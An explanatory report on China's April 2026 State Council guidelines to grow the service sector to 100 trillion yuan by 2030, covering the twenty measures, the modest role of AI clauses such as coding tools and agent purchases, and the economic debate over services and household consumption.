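# China's April 2026 Guidelines on AI and a 100 Trillion Yuan Service Sector

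## What the State Council issued in April 2026

On 21 April 2026 China's State Council published a plan to expand and improve the country's service sector. Its title in English is roughly *Opinions on Expanding the Capacity and Improving the Quality of the Service Sector*, and its official number is Guo Fa [2026] No. 7. English-language reports mostly call it "the guidelines". The goal that made headlines is a service sector of 100 trillion yuan (about $14.6 trillion) by 2030. Artificial intelligence is one of many means to that goal, along with cheaper loans, new standards and foreign-owned hospitals.

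The State Council is China's cabinet. Led by the premier, it directs the central ministries and provincial governments, which have to act on the guidelines. The State Council (2026) addressed the text to the governments of every province, autonomous region and centrally run municipality, and to all of its own ministries, commissions and agencies. It did not address the text to companies, which will have to supply most of the growth. The text was the year's seventh document in the State Council's main series, labeled "Guo Fa".

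### Instructions, not a law

"Opinions" (意见) are a standard type of official document in China, which a higher body uses to tell lower bodies what it wants and roughly how to do it. They carry more weight than the English word suggests, but they are not laws. Laws come from the National People's Congress (China's legislature) and its standing committee. A province that falls short of these guidelines faces no fine or court case.

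The state broadcaster's news service, CCTV News (央视新闻), summarised the orders at the end of the guidelines in *国务院:到2030年 服务业总规模迈上100万亿元台阶* (2026). Provinces are to adapt the measures to local conditions, and ministries are to push them forward in their own fields. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, is to coordinate, monitor and evaluate the work. Governments are also to improve their systems for assessing performance. This last order may have the most force, because assessments affect local officials' careers.

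Lower levels of government issue their own documents to carry out opinions from the centre. The Shanghai municipal government (上海市人民政府, 2026) sent its districts and bureaus "implementation opinions" that set local goals for 2030 of about 6 trillion yuan of value added in services and more than $300 billion of trade in services. The State Council listed science and technology services first among the tasks, whereas Shanghai started with information services, together with AI. At the national level, the NDRC worked with 40 departments to settle on 131 priority tasks for 2026 and 2027, according to *强化全要素保障 优化政策供给* (2026) by the Xinhua reporters Wei Yukun and He Xiao.

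The 100 trillion yuan figure is the only number in the State Council's paragraph on aims. The other aims are qualitative: a better structure, more "China Service" brands, stronger global competitiveness, and a growing "sense of gain" among the public, a stock phrase for people feeling that their lives are improving. Reports in English differ slightly on how firm the number is. *China issues guidelines to improve capacity, quality of service sector* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, says the sector "is expected to reach" 100 trillion yuan. *Why China Needs a World-Class Service Sector* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin Global, gives the aim as pushing the sector past that mark. The Chinese verb means something like stepping up onto a new level, which reads more like an ambition than a quota.

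### What counts as a service

Chinese statisticians define the service sector, more or less, as what remains of the economy after farming, forestry, fishing, mining, manufacturing, utilities and construction. It includes banks, schools, hospitals, shops, haulage firms, software companies, estate agents and government offices. The day after the April conference on the sector, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, wrote in *扩能提质，“中国服务”何以乘势而上？* (2026) that services once stood for street life and the trades that supported ordinary families. Services now make up more than half of the economy.

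The 100 trillion yuan refers to value added, which is the worth of what the sector produces minus what it buys from other sectors. The State Council wrote only of "total scale", and the state broadcaster's English channel, CGTN (2026), turned that into "total output", which in economics is normally a larger quantity. However, the NDRC puts the total scale for 2025 at 80.9 trillion yuan, according to *央地密集部署推进服务业扩能提质 释放服务消费潜力和服务业投资空间* (Shanghai Securities News, 上海证券报, 2026). That fits the official count of value added, which passed 80 trillion yuan for the first time that year. Readers can therefore compare the goal directly with the GDP statistics.

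The State Council divides the service sector into producer services, which mainly businesses buy, and consumer services, which mainly households buy. Producer services include factory software, freight, product design and credit. Consumer services include care for elderly parents, medical treatment, holidays and gym memberships. The government's English summary, gov.cn's *China to expand capacity, improve quality of service sector* (2026), translates the two terms literally as "productive" and "living" services. "Productive" doesn't imply that those services are more useful.

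The line between producer and consumer services is blurry. Couriers deliver for both factories and families, and banks lend to both. The distinction still matters for policy because the State Council has different goals for each. It wants producer services to become more specialised and move to "the high end of the value chain", meaning work such as design and research, where more of the profit lies. It wants consumer services to offer better quality, more variety and more convenience.

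The ten fields under these two labels don't cover everything counted towards the 100 trillion yuan. Real estate, schools and public administration are also services in the statistics, but none has its own heading. A few good or bad years in the property market could therefore change the total without any of the ten fields changing much.

### From the five-year plan to the document

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030, includes an "action" to expand the capacity and improve the quality of services. An action is a named campaign whose tasks the government divides among ministries. On 27 March, the premier and senior colleagues called for fully tapping the sector's potential at a State Council executive meeting, their regular session for settling policy. A national conference on services followed in Beijing on 7 and 8 April, shortly before the guidelines were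 issued.

Xinhua calls the meeting China's first national conference on the service sector. People's Daily's *服务业高质量发展有了“路线图”* (2026) calls it the first of the "new era", the Party's term for the years since Xi Jinping became leader in 2012. The second, narrower claim is safer to repeat. A national conference was unusual ceremony for a sector that Chinese industrial policy had long ranked behind manufacturing.

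Xi sent the conference an instruction, which officials read out. Ministries tend to build their documents around the phrases in such instructions, and the State Council did so here. Yao reported for Reuters that Xi had called for a demand-driven approach coupled with reform and technological empowerment. Two weeks later the State Council named four emphases, repeating Xi's three in nearly the same words and adding openness and cooperation. The research firm Trivium China, in *State Council sets RMB 100 trillion goal for the services sector* (2026), also described the release as formalising the outcomes of the event. The document turned a political decision that had already been made into work for the ministries.

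### The twenty measures

After a statement of overall requirements come twenty numbered headings. CCTV News gave them all, and they fall into four groups. (Caixin Global has twenty measures in five categories, presumably because it counts one of the general parts as a category too.)

| Group | Headings |
|---|---|
| Producer services (6) | Science and technology services; logistics; software and information services; supply-chain finance; energy saving and environmental protection; business services |
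| Consumer services (4) | Services for residents; elderly care and childcare; health; culture, tourism and sport |
| Cross-cutting (4) | Digital and intelligent upgrading; standards; integration with advanced manufacturing and modern farming; opening up |
| Supporting policies (6) | Reform; fiscal and financial tools; infrastructure; stronger businesses; skilled staff; safety supervision |

The instructions under these headings vary a lot in precision. In science and technology services, which cover the work of turning research into products, the State Council wants "leading enterprises in industrial design" and higher standards in engineering surveys, design and supervision. It would be hard to tell when either goal had been met. Its support for patent pools in key industries is more specific. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as a package, so a manufacturer doesn't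 have to bargain with each owner. The State Council also wants a better system for grading how openly institutes share large research instruments, which is a minor item but one that can be checked.

In *瞄准百万亿市场,国务院发文推进服务业扩能提质*, Wen Xin (2026) picks out some of the more practical items for the other producer services. They include a push for breakthroughs in industrial software, which engineers use to design products and run factories, and multimodal transport, which moves goods by ship, rail and road as one continuous shipment. The State Council also wants world-class Chinese consulting brands. Supply-chain finance, which has its own heading, usually means lending to a small supplier against its orders from or invoices to a large buyer. Wen says the whole group is meant to address a mismatch between what producer services offer and what the rest of the economy needs.

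The consumer headings are about supply as much as demand. The State Council wants more good-quality services for residents, elderly care and childcare that meet families' needs, more specialised health services, and new models in culture, tourism and sport. Some of the most tangible help for these services is in the finance section of the supporting policies. According to GMT8 Press (2026), a newswire that translated the guidelines clause by clause, the State Council calls for long-term care insurance, which pays for help when a person can no longer manage alone. The same clause covers more kinds of pension products and the use of "relending" for elderly care, where the central bank lends to commercial banks at low interest rates on condition that they lend the money on for a chosen purpose.

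The third group applies to every kind of service. It contains the heading on digital and intelligent upgrading, where the spread of AI most obviously fits, and the heading on opening up, which most directly affects foreign companies.

### Opening to foreign firms

The State Council wants to widen pilot programmes in value-added telecommunications, biotechnology and hospitals wholly owned by foreign investors. Value-added telecommunications are services that run over the basic network. In an earlier pilot, the Beijing Municipal Government provided for lifting the limits on foreign ownership of app stores and of companies that sell internet access to users. The change applied only in Beijing and excluded online publishing. A pilot of this kind relaxes a national rule in a few places, and the government can then extend it, leave it as it is or quietly drop it.

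The guidelines' call to "further" expand opening continues existing policy. Huanqiu (环球网), a Chinese news site, counts 23 free-trade zones besides the Hainan free-trade port, and 20 places with comprehensive pilots for opening services. A year before the guidelines, the Ministry of Commerce published a plan to reform finance, telecommunications, healthcare, culture and tourism and to attract more foreign capital, as the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China to deepen reforms across key service industries* (2025). The gov.cn summary of the 2026 clause gives no cities or dates. A hospital group deciding where to invest would need both, so the clause only signals a direction until a ministry supplies them.

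The same heading covers cross-border trade. The State Council intends to improve the management of the "negative list" for services trade, which sets out what foreign suppliers may not do, or may do only under conditions. Everything else is open to them on the same terms as to Chinese firms. According to another GMT8 Press bulletin, the State Council also wants better services for companies that send data abroad, such as compliance assessments and security certification. This would make existing controls easier to comply with but would not loosen them. The remaining items are demonstration zones for services trade, closer cooperation with key countries, and more exports of cultural and tourism services.

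### Money, premises and rules

The last six headings cover the conditions service firms work under, and finance has the longest list of tools. The State Council plans temporary interest subsidies on loans to qualifying small and medium-sized private firms in producer services. Yao also lists government investment funds and wider use of real estate investment trusts, which own income-earning property and sell shares in it to investors. The guidelines also support stock-market listings, borrowing and mergers by large service companies, according to *China Issues Document Setting 2030 Service Industry Scale Goal* (2026) from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

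The State Council also wants a system of credit that takes account of brands, trademarks, patents and copyrights. A design studio has little to pledge to a bank, whereas a steelworks can pledge its land and machines. Li Jun, who heads a services-trade institute at the Ministry of Commerce's research academy, told Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) that most service firms are light on assets and short of collateral, while lenders still put great weight on collateral (*要素保障 准入破障 监管适配 国常会加力推进服务业扩能提质*, 2026). Li proposes lending against intellectual property and data. Banks may not want to do this, since a patent is much harder to value and resell than a building.

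On infrastructure, the State Council wants cities to build parking and charging facilities faster, better service centres for farming, and more support for investment in software, research and data, according to GMT8 Press. Elsewhere, it tells officials to remove unreasonable standards and restrictions, and to help both large "backbone" companies and distinctive sole traders. Removing the restrictions may prove the hardest part, harder than budgeting for interest subsidies, because many of them belong to the same ministries and local governments that have been told to remove them.

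### A separate pledge on AI

On 29 April, eight days after the guidelines came out, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China must build its AI independently. His statement was separate from the guidelines, though press reports joined the two. The State Council's overall requirements for services include openness and cooperation as one of four emphases, and they set no condition on whose chips or models the sector should use. The two statements overlap in places, such as industrial software. But Ding made his pledge in a speech, which has no document number and no list of ministries and provinces that must report back on it.

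## What the guidelines ask for on AI

The State Council's main instructions on AI take up only a few lines, under one of the twenty headings, software and information services. Officials are to carry out the "AI+" initiative in depth, speed up the development and use of intelligent coding tools, and support purchases of large models and agent services. The State Council set out the AI+ initiative in August 2025 as a national programme to spread AI through the economy. A large model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of data, like the language models behind chatbots. An agent is software built on such a model that can carry out a task in several steps as well as answer questions.

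Other clauses cover industrial software, industry data, mobile networks and compute (the chips and data centres that run AI). The Hong Kong financial site AASTOCKS translated most of these clauses. The Central News Agency also listed support for open-source communities, where programmers publish code for others to use and improve.

The clause on AI+ creates no new programme, but it probably makes AI harder for officials in charge of commerce, transport or health to treat as somebody else's job, because it is now in the plan for their own sector.

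### Coding tools

An intelligent coding tool writes and corrects software. A programmer describes in ordinary language what a program should do, such as give returning guests a discount on a hotel booking site. The tool sends the request and the relevant parts of the existing code to a large model, which generates new code from patterns it learned in training. Simple tools offer the result as a suggestion. More advanced ones also run the program, read the error messages, change the code and try again until it passes its tests. A person still has to check that the program applies the discount the hotel wanted.

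Software companies are the obvious buyers, since programmers' pay is a large part of their costs. A Beijing scheme is one example of how officials might encourage them. The city's economy and information technology bureau rewards software firms for projects in which they buy or develop code-generation tools, or rent models and compute. Each project must cost at least 5 million yuan (about $730,000) and produce software with AI features. The firm gets back up to 10, 15 or 20% of the qualifying investment, depending on the results, up to a maximum of 30 million yuan.

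Suppose a Beijing firm that makes accounting software spends 10 million yuan on such a project, including licences for a coding tool. It could recover at most 2 million yuan, and only after the project is finished and running. That might lead a firm to buy a tool a year earlier, but would be unlikely to persuade it to buy one it had no use for.

The State Council's guidelines cover both developing AI tools and getting firms to use them, and use matters more for a plan about services. Such tools were already in good supply in April 2026. Caixin's *China Unveils AI-Driven Plan to Build $14 Trillion Service Sector by 2030* (2026) reports that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-source model with better coding and agent abilities, one day before the guidelines came out.

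### Models and agents

A later Chinese policy on agents, published in translation by the newsletter Sinocism, defines an agent by five abilities: perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. For example, when a customer uploads a hospital bill for a health insurance claim, the agent reads it (perception) and looks up the customer's policy and earlier claims (memory). It then works out whether the policy covers the treatment (decision-making), asks for a missing receipt (interaction) and enters the claim in the payment system (execution). A plain chatbot would only explain how to file the claim.

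The agent works in a loop: the model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. A mistake in reading the bill can therefore affect every later step, so a careful insurer would require a person to approve any payment before it is made. With an agent *service*, the insurer pays a supplier for this system, by the month or by the amount of use, instead of building it.

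Financial firms had begun to adopt agents before the guidelines. 赛迪网's collection of Chinese AI projects, *“AI 中国”生态范式集（2025）* (2025), includes an agent development platform at the insurer Haigang Life and an agent platform at the brokerage SDIC Securities.

A smaller buyer, a studio in Changsha that makes animated short dramas, uses AI software from Wondershare at every stage from the script to the finished video. CCTV News reported that five or six people now finish a 60-episode series totaling 120 minutes in one to two weeks. Similar work used to take dozens of people months. Bought-in services of this kind make up about 20% of the studio's production costs. CCTV's report was a showcase for the guidelines, so the example is presumably flattering, though the report does mention that some tools generate characters whose appearance keeps changing.

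The clause on purchases does not specify who should buy or who should pay. Trivium China's *Beijing nudges SOEs to adopt agentic AI* (2026) interprets it as a hint to state-owned enterprises. This is plausible, because their managers answer to the state and have reason to act on a hint that a private restaurant chain could ignore. But the wording does not limit the clause to state-owned enterprises.

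Subsidies are another way to support purchases. In July 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025) announced 300 million yuan of "model vouchers" for organisations that use another company's large model, either over the internet or installed on their own machines. A voucher covers up to half of the approved contract, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, so the money would fund only 60 vouchers of the maximum size. The commission also set aside 600 million yuan for compute and 100 million yuan for training data.

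The State Council was less specific. In GMT8 Press's translation, its interest subsidies for smaller producer-service firms aren't tied to AI. A logistics firm could perhaps spend a subsidised loan on an agent service, but it could also spend it on forklifts. The clause gives provinces a reason to copy Shanghai, but they have to find the money themselves.

### Industrial software, data and networks

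The State Council wants breakthroughs in industrial software, as well as centres for compatibility testing and demonstration in key industries. A factory that changes its design software has to know that its old drawings will open correctly and that its machines will accept the new program's instructions. A centre could test for both and show other factories a working installation, which would lower the risk of switching, including from foreign software to Chinese.

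As reported, this clause doesn't mention AI, but local governments have added it. The Shanghai municipal government included "AI+ industrial software" in its version of the guidelines. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Action Plan for Developing “AI+” Industrial Software in Jiangsu Issued* (2026) describes a three-year plan, issued in August 2026, to build AI into industrial software.

The data clause relates more directly to AI, because models need examples to learn from. An industry dataset might hold years of vibration readings from pumps, each marked with the date the pump failed, so that a model could learn to predict the next failure. Few companies have enough of these records on their own. Cui Shan, who heads the factory-control company Supcon, told CCTV News that industrial data is scattered and that his customers don't share it with others in the same trade. He hopes the guidelines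 will get the data released for training.

To bring that about, the State Council wants "data cooperation consortia", high-quality industry datasets, and graded rules for settling who has rights over data and what it is worth. The rules may matter most, because a chemical plant has little reason to share its readings if a competitor benefits and nobody pays. However, the State Council only wants officials to "explore" the rules, one of the weakest verbs in Chinese policy writing.

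Some local platforms already exist. People's Daily Online's *Digital intelligence accelerates growth of China's service sector* (2026) describes companies in Beijing's Chaoyang District that have started using long-unused data in engineering, healthcare and manufacturing.

The clauses on networks are mostly telecommunications policy, covering wider use of 5G, its upgrade 5G-A, satellite internet services, and research on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The industry expects the first commercial 6G networks around 2030, so 6G can contribute very little to the 100 trillion yuan. The State Council also asks for "orderly" deployment of computing capacity, probably because it worries about local governments building data centres that stand half empty. It wants better cloud services and more edge computing, which means processing data close to where it arises, for example inside a warehouse.

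### AI under other headings

AI also comes up under science and technology services, where *服务业扩能提质成为国民经济重要支柱* (Guo Zhen, 2026), a research note from Xinhua's economic information service, lists "national AI application pilot bases" among the tasks. At a pilot base, companies can test technology that has left the laboratory but is not yet on the market. For example, a company could try out a weld-inspection system under realistic conditions before selling it to a shipyard.

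Under another of the twenty headings, the guidelines ask for the digital and intelligent upgrading of services in general. The Chinese term, 数智化, combines "digital" and "intelligent", and in practice it can cover anything from a restaurant's ordering app to machines that work without people. An open-pit mine in Xinjiang, for example, uses more than a hundred driverless trucks that load, steer around obstacles, unload and refuel. CCTV News reported that they had covered over 5.6 million kilometres in almost a year. Driverless trucks are expensive, so some big mines replace their fleets gradually, and the supplier has to prepare its system for meeting human drivers at junctions, partly by using simulated traffic. CCTV presented the trucks as an example of modern logistics, a heading whose title does not mention AI.

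### What the 2025 opinions already said

Most of this was already policy. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) published its opinions on the AI+ initiative (Guo Fa [2025] No. 11), which cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. Unlike the service guidelines, these opinions set targets for AI itself. The penetration rate of "new generation" intelligent terminals and agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society", though this goal has no numerical target.

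The percentages are loosely defined. The State Council didn't say whether 70% refers to people, households, companies or devices. It also grouped agents with terminals, which are a broad category. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2025) gives connected cars, AI phones and smart-home equipment as examples, and calls the 2027 figure an optimistic estimate. Depending on how officials count, China could get most of the way to 70% because people replace their phones, even if no law firm or freight company uses an agent.

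| Subject | Opinions of August 2025 | Guidelines of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Smarter research and development tools in general | Intelligent coding tools by name |
| Models and agents | Agents in finance, law, logistics and other services; models and agents sold as services | Support for purchases of both |
| Industrial software | Faster breakthroughs | The same, with testing and demonstration centres |
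| Data | High-quality AI datasets, clearer property rights, payment for data | Industry datasets, data consortia, graded rules on rights and pricing |
| 6G | Joint research with AI | 6G research alongside 5G and satellite services |
| Pilot bases | National AI application pilot bases | The same |
| Adoption of agents and terminals | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | No target reported |

The additions are small but tend to support customers. In 2025 the State Council wanted suppliers to develop "Agent as a Service" and mentioned government procurement as a policy tool. In 2026 it asked officials to support purchases. The mention of coding tools and the centres for industrial software are also new. The rest repeats earlier policy in more detail, particularly on data.

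Companies would still learn more about what the government expects of AI in services from the 2025 opinions, which cover elderly care, childcare, housekeeping and medical diagnosis, and suggest that firms try combining staffed and unstaffed service. The industry ministry also seems to give the 2025 opinions more weight. When it called for more purchases of models and agents in August 2026, it cited them as its basis and not the service guidelines, according to the full notice in 央视网's *工信部：加大大模型、智能体、Token等服务采购力度* (2026).

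### Is the plan "AI-driven"?

The description comes from the headline of Caixin's 22 April article. In the article itself, Caixin wrote that the cabinet had placed AI and coding tools "at the center of the strategy". Less than two hours later, Caixin's *Business Brief (April 22)* (2026) used milder wording, saying only that China was aiming for a 100 trillion yuan service sector "With AI Push".

The stronger wording also appeared on 1 May in Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026), which described the guidelines as "aimed at using AI to build a $14 trillion service sector". The article mentioned them alongside Ding's pledge and China's decision to block Meta from buying the AI startup Manus. Semafor quoted Caixin on Beijing's wish to integrate AI across the whole economy, so its account adds little independent support for Caixin's reading.

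By contrast, the government's own English summary, which gov.cn published on 21 April, does not mention AI, and neither does the one Xinhua published later that evening. The closest either comes to it is a reference to technology services and to software and information services. A longer Chinese explainer by Xinhua reporters, which the statistics bureau's newspaper 中国信息报 (2026) reprinted, goes through the policy headings without mentioning AI either. Omission from a short summary is weak evidence, though, since the gov.cn version also leaves out long-term care insurance, which is certainly in the guidelines.

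None of the guidelines' twenty headings contains the words "artificial intelligence", but the text names AI under at least two of them, those on software and information services and on science and technology services. A generous count would include the heading on digital and intelligent upgrading, making three. An AI-generated digest on Caixin's page also mentions AI in trade, tourism and healthcare. If each of those stands for a separate task, the total is about six.

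The State Council also did not mention AI in the overall requirements or the goals for 2030, where a central theme would normally appear. The closest phrase in the overall requirements is "empowerment through science and technology".

No AI clause in the published accounts has a number, a budget or a deadline of its own. The closest is the clause on datasets, which calls for "a number of" them to be built. Chinese officials have set measurable AI targets elsewhere. Their plan for AI in manufacturing calls for two or three globally influential companies, 1,000 benchmark enterprises and the deep application of three to five general-purpose large models, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

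Caixin's reading is stronger than the count suggests. AI can be useful under almost any heading, as the driverless trucks show, so counting headings is a crude way to measure its role. The AI+ initiative already had its targets, so the State Council did not need to repeat them. The software heading also covers a fast-growing part of the economy. Value added in information transmission, software and IT services rose by 10.6% in the first quarter of 2026, CCTV News reported. A few lines that speed up that industry could do more to help reach a 100 trillion yuan service sector than a long passage on housekeeping. However, the growth figure predates the guidelines and doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

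Another, simpler explanation for the headline is that reporters look for what is new, and coding tools and agent purchases were among the few new items in the document.

Other close readers did not exaggerate the role of AI. Trivium China described the guidelines as industrial policy for services in its main note and discussed AI agents in a separate note for technology readers. A State Council meeting on the service sector in October 2026 promised support with financing, land, skilled staff and data. The Economic Information Daily report on that meeting mentions AI once, in an analyst's list of promising fields, after logistics and product design.

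"AI-driven" is therefore too strong, and "with AI push" is about right. AI is the most eye-catching part of one task and a tool for several others, but the plan would still make sense without any mention of AI. Semafor's version is further off than Caixin's because AI can't be the means of building a 100 trillion yuan sector when 80.9 trillion yuan of it already existed in 2025.

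## The government's case for growth through services, and how demanding its target is

Chinese leaders give three main reasons for wanting more services: they help manufacturers move into more profitable products, meet needs that families increasingly pay for, and create jobs. Xi Jinping named all three in his instruction to the April conference, according to *Xi underlines high quality in services* (Ji and Zhong, 2026), and the State Council repeated them in the opening sentence of the guidelines. In June, an NDRC article in People's Daily added that services strengthen domestic demand.

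The government is also turning to services because some older sources of growth are failing. Yao wrote in April that Beijing was trying to move some of its stimulus out of transport, housing and industrial projects, which have sometimes wasted the money. In the first three quarters of 2026, fixed investment fell by 7.2% and investment in property development by 20.6%, according to official figures in 中国网's *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). Exports, by contrast, rose by 16.4%, but they depend on foreign buyers and foreign tariffs.

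### Services in the statistics

Services made up 57.7% of GDP in 2025 and accounted for 61.4% of that year's increase in GDP, 中国信息报 reported. The second share was higher because services grew by 5.4% while the whole economy grew by 5.0%.

The figures for the first three quarters of 2026 look better still, with services at 58.7% of GDP and 66.3% of growth, according to 上海证券报. The table compares them with the same months of 2025, using Xinhua's *China's service output up 5.4 pct in first three quarters* (2025) and the National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Third Quarter of 2025*.

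| Measure | First three quarters of 2025 | First three quarters of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services as a share of GDP | 58.4% | 58.7% |
| Services as a share of GDP growth | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| Growth of services | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Growth of industry and construction | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Growth of GDP | 5.2% | 4.6% |

Officials present services' rising share of economic growth as good news. China Daily's *Services emerging as key driver* (2026) reports that Li Chunfang, a deputy department head at the NDRC, highlighted the first-half figure of 66.1% at a September news conference. The share rose because industry and construction slowed a lot while services slowed only slightly. A sector that makes up 58.7% of the economy and grows by 5.2% adds about 3.1 percentage points to growth, or two thirds of the 4.6% total.

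In May, a Xinhua round table on the guidelines put services at 61.7% of GDP, but that figure covers only the first quarter of 2026. Services tend to make up a larger share of GDP in winter, when farms and building sites do less, so the difference from the full-year figure of 57.7% does not show that the economy's structure changed in three months.

### The argument from shortage

The government mainly argues that China has too few good services for the people and firms that want them. *China's service economy is having its moment* (Zhang Shasha, 2026) paraphrases Shen Danyang, who led the drafting of the premier's annual work report, as describing "a persistent mismatch where demand outpaces supply". If he is right, the remedy is to help suppliers, as most of the twenty measures do.

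Officials base the case for producer services on the needs of manufacturing. Li told the round table that China has had the world's largest manufacturing sector for 16 years in a row, and that only strong Chinese services can support higher-end Chinese manufacturing. For instance, a maker of hospital scanners needs design, software, safety testing and certificates that foreign regulators accept, as well as an assembly line. If local firms provide these services badly, the maker either buys them abroad or sells a cheaper scanner. Vice industry minister Ke Jixin pointed to one such gap at the news conference on 28 April, saying that professional support for turning research into products is still insufficient, according to Xinhua's *China steps up efforts to improve capacity, quality of service sector* (2026).

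Zhang Shasha reports that the value added of producer services rose 53% over the last five-year plan, from 27.57 trillion to 42.18 trillion yuan. They now make up slightly more than half of the service sector. Since they are already this large, the official complaint about them makes sense only as one about quality and fit, and officials give few figures to show how poor the fit is.

Consumer services are in short supply in China. The country has about 30 care beds for every 1,000 older people, far fewer than many rich countries, according to Reuters' *China can't make consumers buy goods, so it leans on services* (2026). Lily Yang, a 56-year-old retired bank manager, put 2 million yuan (about $290,000) into insurance-linked plans to secure a place at a 500-bed care home in Beijing that is nearly full. China's central bank has called inadequate supply the biggest problem in the sector, and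 the brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan Securities estimates that investment in services falls 3.3 trillion yuan short.

Officials also argue from other countries' experience. The economist Wang Yiming wrote in China Daily's *Stronger services to inject more impetus* (2026) that the share of services in consumption tends to rise faster once GDP per head is between $10,000 and $20,000. China's was close to $14,000 in 2025. Xiao Hongwei of the State Information Center, a government research body, made much the same point to the business news outlet Yicai, with a threshold of $13,000. Services made up 46.1% of spending per head in China in 2025, up from 40.3% in 2014, and Yao puts the American figure at about 70%. On this view, demand for services will grow anyway, and the government's job is to make sure there are clinics and nurseries to meet it.

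That comparison has a weakness, because GDP per person doesn't measure household income. In the first three quarters of 2026, disposable income was 34,230 yuan per person, less than half of GDP per person, which was roughly 76,000 yuan. A Chinese family may therefore have less to spend on a nursery than a family in another country with the same GDP per person.

### The objection from household spending

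Stephen Roach, an American economist who has followed China's economy for decades, thinks the government has been building services without fixing what keeps families from spending. He wrote in *China's Last Structural Paradox*, before the guidelines came out, that services' share of GDP rose by 13 percentage points between 2007 and 2023, while household consumption's share rose by only 3, from 36.6% to 39.6%. In most advanced economies, the two shares move together.

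Roach's explanation is that people save because they fear old age and illness. China is ageing quickly, and its pensions and health insurance cover nearly everyone but pay little. He puts household saving at about 35% of GDP, compared with an average of 14% in the rich countries of the OECD. He puts China's social spending at just under 12% of GDP, compared with 21% in those countries. More service jobs and higher wages don't raise consumption much if families save the extra money. He wants Beijing to aim for household consumption of 50% of GDP by 2035 and to build the welfare reforms around that target.

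Fred Neumann, chief Asia economist at HSBC, told Reuters that rebalancing is mainly about consumption versus investment, and less about goods versus services. A country could buy fewer goods and more services and still consume too little. He still expects demand for services to grow faster than demand for goods as households get richer and older. Louis Kuijs of S&P Global Ratings doubts that local officials will change their habits, partly because factories are easier to tax. Lynn Song, chief Greater China economist at ING, considers a higher consumption rate "completely realistic" if policymakers are committed enough.

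Some of the evidence fits both sides. Feng, a 68-year-old in Beijing, told Reuters that she and her husband live on 10,000 yuan a month and can't afford a retirement home. A bigger pension would solve her problem, but so would cheaper retirement homes, which is what she asked for. Yang, who lives in the same city, has money but few beds to choose from.

The investment figures are weaker evidence for a shortage than they look. Cui Yanxin, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, told Shanghai Securities News that investment in services fell by 10% in the first three quarters of 2026, more than investment overall, and that this directly limits the supply of good services. But the services figure includes property development, where investment fell by a fifth, so total services investment could fall sharply even if spending on care homes rose.

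Retail sales are more informative. In the same nine months, disposable income per head rose by 5.3% before inflation, while retail sales of goods and services together rose by only 2.6%, so households were evidently holding back. Most of the weakness was in goods, where sales grew by 1.0% even though supply was plentiful. Sales of services grew by 5.0%, almost as fast as income. Roach therefore seems right about caution in general, but it has held back spending on cars and sofas much more than spending on travel and phone services.

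Both sides tend to overlook who buys the services. Producer services, which are sold to businesses and make up more than half of the sector, can grow for years while households stay cautious, and this probably explains much of Roach's paradox. Leasing and business services grew fastest in the first three quarters of 2026, at 12.3%, followed by information and software services at 10.4%, while hotels and restaurants grew 5.5%. Weak household spending is therefore a serious objection to the claim that the plan will give China a consumer-led economy, but a much less serious one to the claim that services can reach 100 trillion yuan.

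### The official reply

Officials acknowledge that demand is weak. At the statistics bureau's April briefing, spokesman Mao Shengyong said that people's ability and willingness to spend needed strengthening, and that high-quality goods and services could not yet fully meet demand, according to 中国信息报. The government says it will work on both demand and supply. In December 2025, an official at the Party's central economic office promised to raise household incomes and basic pensions while increasing supply and removing unreasonable restrictions, as China Daily's *Consumption top driver in Five-Year Plan* (2025) reported.

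The State Council has since approved a plan to expand consumption between 2026 and 2030, the first national plan devoted to the subject. Wang Yiming writes that the plan puts better services and people's well-being first among its tasks and calls for a "marked increase" in the household consumption rate, the share of GDP that households consume. That rate was 40% in 2025, about 8 points below the average for upper-middle-income countries. Neither Wang's account of the consumption plan nor Yao's account of the five-year plan gives a number for the increase. Reuters reports that most policy advisers favour a rate of 45% by 2030.

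The consumption plan aims for retail sales of consumer goods, including restaurant spending, to reach around 60 trillion yuan by 2030. They came to 37 trillion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, an annual rate of a little over 49 trillion, and grew by just 1.1%. They would have to grow by about 4 to 5% a year to reach the target. This goal is harder to meet than the one for services, and it depends directly on households.

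Some money has gone to the demand side. In Reuters' March 2025 article *China urged to ramp up support for services consumption*, Yan Se, an economist at Peking University, urged the government to extend its consumer subsidies from goods to services. By September 2026 the country had a nationwide subsidy for elderly care. But cheap central bank loans and interest subsidies still go to service firms, and neither gives Feng a larger pension. Raising pensions enough to change how much people save would cost far more than any of these measures, and officials have been least specific about this part of the reply.

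### From 80.89 trillion to 100 trillion

The target is not very demanding. Services produced 80.89 trillion yuan of value added in 2025, so reaching 100 trillion means an increase of 19.11 trillion, or 23.6%. Officials round this up to 20 trillion, as deputy NDRC head Shen Zhulin did on 28 April in Zhang and Zhong (2026), in *Support for services sector stepping up*. Over five years the annual rate, g, has to satisfy

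80.89 × (1 + g)⁵ = 100

and g comes out at about 4.3%. In 2025 services grew by 5.4%. If they kept that up and prices stayed flat, the sector would be worth 85.3 trillion yuan in 2026, 89.9 trillion in 2027, 94.7 trillion in 2028 and 99.8 trillion in 2029. It would pass the target early in the final year and finish 2030 at 105.2 trillion.

Between 2021 and 2025 the service sector passed 60, 70 and 80 trillion yuan in turn. It grew by more than a third in those five years, and now has to grow by less than a quarter to reach 100 trillion.

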